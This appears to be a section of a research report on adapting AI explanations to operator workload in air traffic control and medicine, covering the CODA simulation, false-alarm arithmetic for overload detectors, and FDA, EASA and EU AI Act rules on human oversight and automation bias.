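In *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, Bonelli (2025) reports the project's final simulation. In March 2025, four controllers in Madrid handled traffic that rose gradually, fell gradually or came in two sudden bursts. The prototype handed whole flights to the AI, either automatically or with the controller's approval, and marked them with a yellow circle. Controllers could always take a flight back.

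| What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts between aircraft in peak traffic | Reduced |
| Predictions of workload and fatigue | Reasonably good |
| Predictions of stress and vigilance | Less accurate, and slow to change |

Bonelli attributes the lack of a significant change in workload to the effort of learning the system and monitoring the flights the AI was handling. A CODA announcement lists workload among the improvements, but the slides are more specific, so "no significant change" is the safer reading.

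Four controllers are too few to settle any of this. If each were equally likely to improve or get worse on a measure, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. The results justify a larger trial but do not show how much such a system would help.

The headset reliably assessed all four mental states as they occurred, so the difficulty was in forecasting stress and vigilance. A system with this weakness can prepare for a peak in workload but can react to stress only once the controller feels it.

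CODA adapted the division of work between the controller and the AI, but not the length of explanations. Controllers could open an explanation of why the AI had stepped in, but the simulation did not compare shorter and longer versions. In the design by Veyrié and colleagues, a brief reason such as "predicted traffic and task load high" appears with each proposal, and more detail is available on request. That example takes a second and a half to read and explains why the assistant is offering help, but not why a recommended action is right.

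### How often an overload signal is right

Any system that reacts to body signals will sometimes react to a false alarm. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10 per cent of the time, and a detector is right 85 per cent of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. In 1,000 readings, 100 come from an overloaded operator, and the detector catches 85 of them. The other 900 produce 135 false alarms. Only 85 of the 220 alarms, or 39 per cent, are correct.

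| Version of the detector | Correct signals | False alarms | Missed overloads | Share of signals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 85% of the time | 85 | 135 | 15 | 39% |
| Right 95% of the time | 95 | 45 | 5 | 68% |
| Right 85% of the time, two readings must agree | 72 | 20 | 28 | 78% |
| Right 85% of the time, used only when half of readings come from overload | 425 | 75 | 75 | 85% |

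The third row corresponds to CODA's minimum time before a change. It makes signals more trustworthy but misses more overloads and delays the response. The row also assumes that errors in the two readings are independent, but a loose electrode would distort both in the same way.

In the last row, the software uses the sensor only during events such as a flood of alarms, when overload is common, so the same detector is right far more often. This is a strong reason to combine body signals with information about the situation. CODA uses both, but because its formula takes the highest score, a false reading of the controller's mental state could trigger a proposal even in light traffic.

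Whether 39 per cent is good enough depends on what the system does in response to the signal. If a shorter explanation saves an overloaded operator five seconds, the 85 correct signals save 425 seconds. If reopening the full text after a false alarm takes two seconds, the 135 false alarms waste 270 seconds, and the system still saves time overall. If reopening takes four seconds, they waste 540 seconds, which is more than the correct signals save. False alarms matter more when the system hands over a flight, because the controller has to notice the change and take the flight back.

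### When the display changes at a bad moment

Even a correct signal can trigger a harmful change to the display. A controller under stress takes in less of the display, so a rearranged screen can be one more thing to work out. In the last CODA workshop, controllers objected to having only five seconds to veto a handover and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, because a change affects how they plan their traffic. A pilot with half a minute to act could not have that much notice, so it may be better to leave the display unchanged in such an emergency.

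Difficult cases also tend to raise workload, so a system that shortens explanations under high workload will remove detail when the decision is hardest. Under the rules by Wen and colleagues, an overloaded pilot sees only essential commands. In the earlier experiment with blurred pictures, people under high workload were much worse at resisting wrong advice, so giving them a command without a reason could be risky. Showing less information doesn't necessarily reduce workload. In the model by Akash and colleagues, people with high workload were more likely to stay in that state with low detail than with medium detail, possibly because they had too little information to decide.

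One remedy is to protect part of the message from shortening. The main reason for the recommendation, the strongest reason against it and the word "borderline" could always stay on the screen, while background and figures disappear. The protected part would then depend on how close the decision is, not on the operator's workload.

Operators also need to know what they will see. Veyrié and colleagues kept CODA to three modes so that controllers could remember what each one does, and the current mode is always visible. Controllers in the workshops found three levels workable. They wanted to see their own mental-state data mostly on request, with an automatic alert only for something like fatigue, since constant feedback could distract them. These are opinions about prototypes, and most of these details came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended. Nobody measured whether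 these design choices reduced confusion or workload.

Few experiments have tested explanation detail itself. Cartocci and colleagues measured controllers' workload with and without an explanation, but each display stayed the same throughout a scenario. They recommend systems that adjust the level of explanation to the user and the task, but they did not test one. A direct test would give professionals the same recommendations, some of them wrong, with three kinds of explanation: always short, shortened when workload is high, and shortened just as often but at random.

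Disagreement between the operator and the AI may be a better trigger for explanations than stress. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research in which controllers valued explanations most when the AI's advice conflicted with their own judgement, and often did not need them when the two agreed. Software can detect a disagreement without sensors if the operator has entered a preferred option. The German alternate-airport assistant already lets pilots mark the airport they prefer, so it could expand the explanation whenever its first recommendation differs from theirs.

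## What regulators require

Regulators have dealt with time pressure in two different ways. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers that a clinician who is short of time may be unable to check a recommendation, so it keeps software for urgent decisions under its rules for medical devices. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks designers to fit the explanation to the operator and the situation.

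### When US software counts as a medical device

Under US law, software can be a medical device, but Congress has excluded some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. It replaced a version issued on 6 January and is not legally binding. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

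- *Inputs* (criterion 1): it does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- *Information* (criterion 2): it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- *Recommendation* (criterion 3): it supports a professional's judgement about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace or direct that judgement.
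- *Review* (criterion 4): it lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Two of the FDA's own examples fall on opposite sides of the line:

| Condition | Treatment options for kidney failure | Alarm for sepsis or stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Met: diagnosis, test results and demographics from the record | Met: medical information about the patient |
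| Information | Met | Met |
| Recommendation | Met: a list of options from practice guidelines | Not met: a specific diagnosis or directive |
| Review | Met: the doctor has time to understand the guidelines | Not met: the decision is urgent |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

The kidney software also has to show how the patient's details match the guidelines and whether any expected information was missing from the record. The hypothetical sepsis score from earlier in this report would be a device no matter how good its explanation was, so the FDA could regulate it. Many devices need the agency's clearance or approval before sale.

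### Why the FDA moved the rule on urgent decisions

The FDA's 2022 guidance placed time-critical use under the recommendation condition. In January 2026, the FDA moved it to the review condition, reasoning that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. The National Law Review noticed that the new guidance still tied urgent use to the recommendation condition in at least one place, and the FDA deleted such references on 29 January. Most of the urgent examples are still listed as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", a remnant of the earlier rule.

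According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency's overall approach to urgent software is the same as before. But the revised guidance gives a new reason for it, which is that people cannot check the software's advice in time. An experiment could test that claim.

The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This change doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, because that software fails the review condition.

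Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA also moved its discussion of *automation bias* to the review condition. The term covers both over-reliance and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA states that automation bias increases when action is urgent. The alien puzzles support this for advice that comes first, but the luggage experiments do not, so the effect is less uniform than the guidance implies.

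Covington adds that the FDA has still not defined "time critical", though the examples suggest a wide category. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke can escape enforcement, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure counts as time-critical even though no period is stated.

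The FDA's reason, lack of reading time, fits a trauma team much better than a ward doctor who gets an early warning like those the Australian clinicians discussed. It is a weak reason for regulating the ward software, because a doctor may have more than a few seconds to read a prediction about the next 24 hours. There may be good grounds for regulating both kinds of software, such as the harm an error could do.

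The rule also gives companies a strong reason to explain non-urgent software well, because a poor explanation can make it a medical device. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the review condition partly because it does not show which variables most influenced its advice. The FDA also recommends putting the most relevant information first and offering further detail, to avoid overloading the reader. A company gains no exemption by doing any of this for an urgent alarm. The guidance covers which software is a device, not the requirements that devices must meet, so it does not cover what the alarm's explanation must contain.

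### What EASA asks of an explanation

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, anticipates future rules and is not binding. It separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from *operational explainability*, which is for people using the system. Simple aids that leave the operator's work unchanged need no new explanations, but a system that recommends a diversion airport needs them because the pilot has to decide whether to accept its advice.

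Each objective has a number. These are the main ones for explanations during operation:

| Objective | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Relevance (EXP-12) | Enable the operator to judge from the explanation whether the decision or action is appropriate |
| Level of detail (EXP-13) | Set it according to the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and general trust in the system |
| Timing (EXP-15) | Decide when the explanation is available, considering urgency, the operator's needs and the effect on the operation |
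| More on request (EXP-16) | Let the operator ask for an explanation or further detail |
| Validity (EXP-17) | Ensure that the explanation is valid for each output that matters to the task |

The Alicante runway assistant is one application of this approach.

EASA suggests six things a relevant explanation might contain: the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made, and its data sources. At only seven words each, they would add up to 42 words and take more than ten seconds to read. The hypothetical time budget in the first section left seven seconds. EASA does not require all six, so the designer has to choose, and an operator in a hurry needs the ones that could reveal an error.

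EASA recommends concise explanations in urgent situations because a long one is useless if the operator cannot absorb it. It also suggests that operators who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more. Matching detail to trust makes sense for winning acceptance, but it could be harmful if the explanation is meant to help operators judge whether the advice is appropriate, as the relevance objective requires, because those most likely to follow wrong advice would see the least evidence against it.

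EASA's guidance on when to explain includes training. It uses the term *latent explainability* for what operators have learned beforehand and can use to work out why the system is acting as it is. During operation, the system should give information before an action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, partly to avoid startling the crew. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from one, and suggests giving it afterwards.

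This is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep urgent explanations concise. One reading is that a short reason suits an operator who has half a minute, while a pilot with five seconds, as with TCAS, is better off without one. But EASA doesn't specify how much time an operator needs for a reason to be appropriate.

Validity gets the least attention. The concept paper has one sentence on it and proposes no way to demonstrate it, even though different tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of UK airspace for testing AI agents, proposes to establish validity by having people assess how well the agents plan. That would mostly test plausibility rather than faithfulness, so it would also need tests on the model itself.

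### From concept paper to aviation rules

EASA began turning these ideas into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the work, gives its purpose as meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act and enabling the use of AI in aviation.

The proposal keeps explainability and human oversight as required topics. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it also classifies systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the requirements to each system's effect on safety. The main change is in legal form, as the proposal would replace exploratory objectives with detailed specifications for all areas of aviation. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also show EASA moving over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, where designers can treat it as a matter of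 displays, tasks and training.

EASA's specifications were not yet binding in September 2026, when the agency still described them as a proposal. A second proposal has to connect them to the existing rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

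In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It extends the paper's scope to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to a blog post about its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), operational explainability still means the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment.

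### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

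Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply it to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026, but then postponed it in an amending law, which received the EU Council's final approval in June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new dates depend on the system:

| System | How Article 14 takes effect |
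|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as emergency patient triage and safety components in electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need outside assessment under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in aircraft and air traffic control | Through aviation rules, which have to take the requirement into account |

Some other changes to the Act, described in THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), have applied since 2 December 2026.

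For a power plant, much depends on whether the AI system counts as a safety component. The amended definition, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. A system that helps operators respond to a dangerous fault would probably qualify, while one that only saves fuel might not.

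Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal for operators under time pressure, because it does not let them identify which recommendation is wrong or give them more time to check. The ability to override a recommendation has the same limit, because operators need a reason to use it.

### Evidence that operators can use an explanation in time

None of these rules explicitly requires a developer to show that operators can find, read and use an explanation before time runs out. The FDA presumes that users making urgent decisions can't review the basis of advice, so it doesn't need to measure whether they can. For other software, it says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Article 14 sets no time limit and prescribes no test.

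EASA comes closest to requiring a timed demonstration. Under the objectives in its concept paper, an explanation must let the operator judge an action, and its timing must suit the urgency, so a certifying authority could reasonably ask for such a demonstration. But the paper does not require one, and a designer could try to meet the objectives with a reasoned argument and operators' opinions.

There is a good case against adding a separate reading test. Operators do not need to read an explanation if another safeguard, such as a second pilot, an independent alarm or a well-practised procedure, catches the error. A reading test could also reward the wrong design, since the misleading two-reason sepsis message would pass easily. No single limit would suit both a cockpit and a control tower. Regulators ultimately care whether the operator and the system together take a safe action in time,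 and they can test that directly.

A realistic test of AI explanations would use trained operators, a representative workload and the system's actual delays. A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of aviation authorities partly supports this approach. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal operations. Flight-deck rules already require designs that help prevent crew errors and manage those that occur. EASA acknowledges that the EU's air traffic management rules have no equivalent requirement for equipment design, so the regulatory gap is larger for controllers than for pilots.

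The test would also have to include wrong recommendations, which makes it expensive because it needs many simulator sessions. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and each session contains 20, an error would occur naturally about once in 50 sessions. Researchers therefore have to plant errors, but only about one per session, or operators will start to expect them. If the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than 5 per cent of such errors, the test needs 59 planted errors, and so about 59 sessions, even if operators catch every one. This is because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 20 errors and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the same level of confidence.

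A whole-system test also does not show whether the explanation contributed to the operators' success, as with the short alerts in the MIT flight simulator. This matters little when approval rests on the whole system's performance, but a great deal when a developer argues that the AI needs less scrutiny because a human will check its advice.

EASA's conference paper contains a principle that could settle when to ask developers for more evidence. It covers AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such verification. Applied to advice for operators, the principle would require a developer who counts on the operator's check as a safeguard to prove that the check works in the time available. The developer would give operators the planted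 errors with and without the explanation, and count how many they caught before the deadline.
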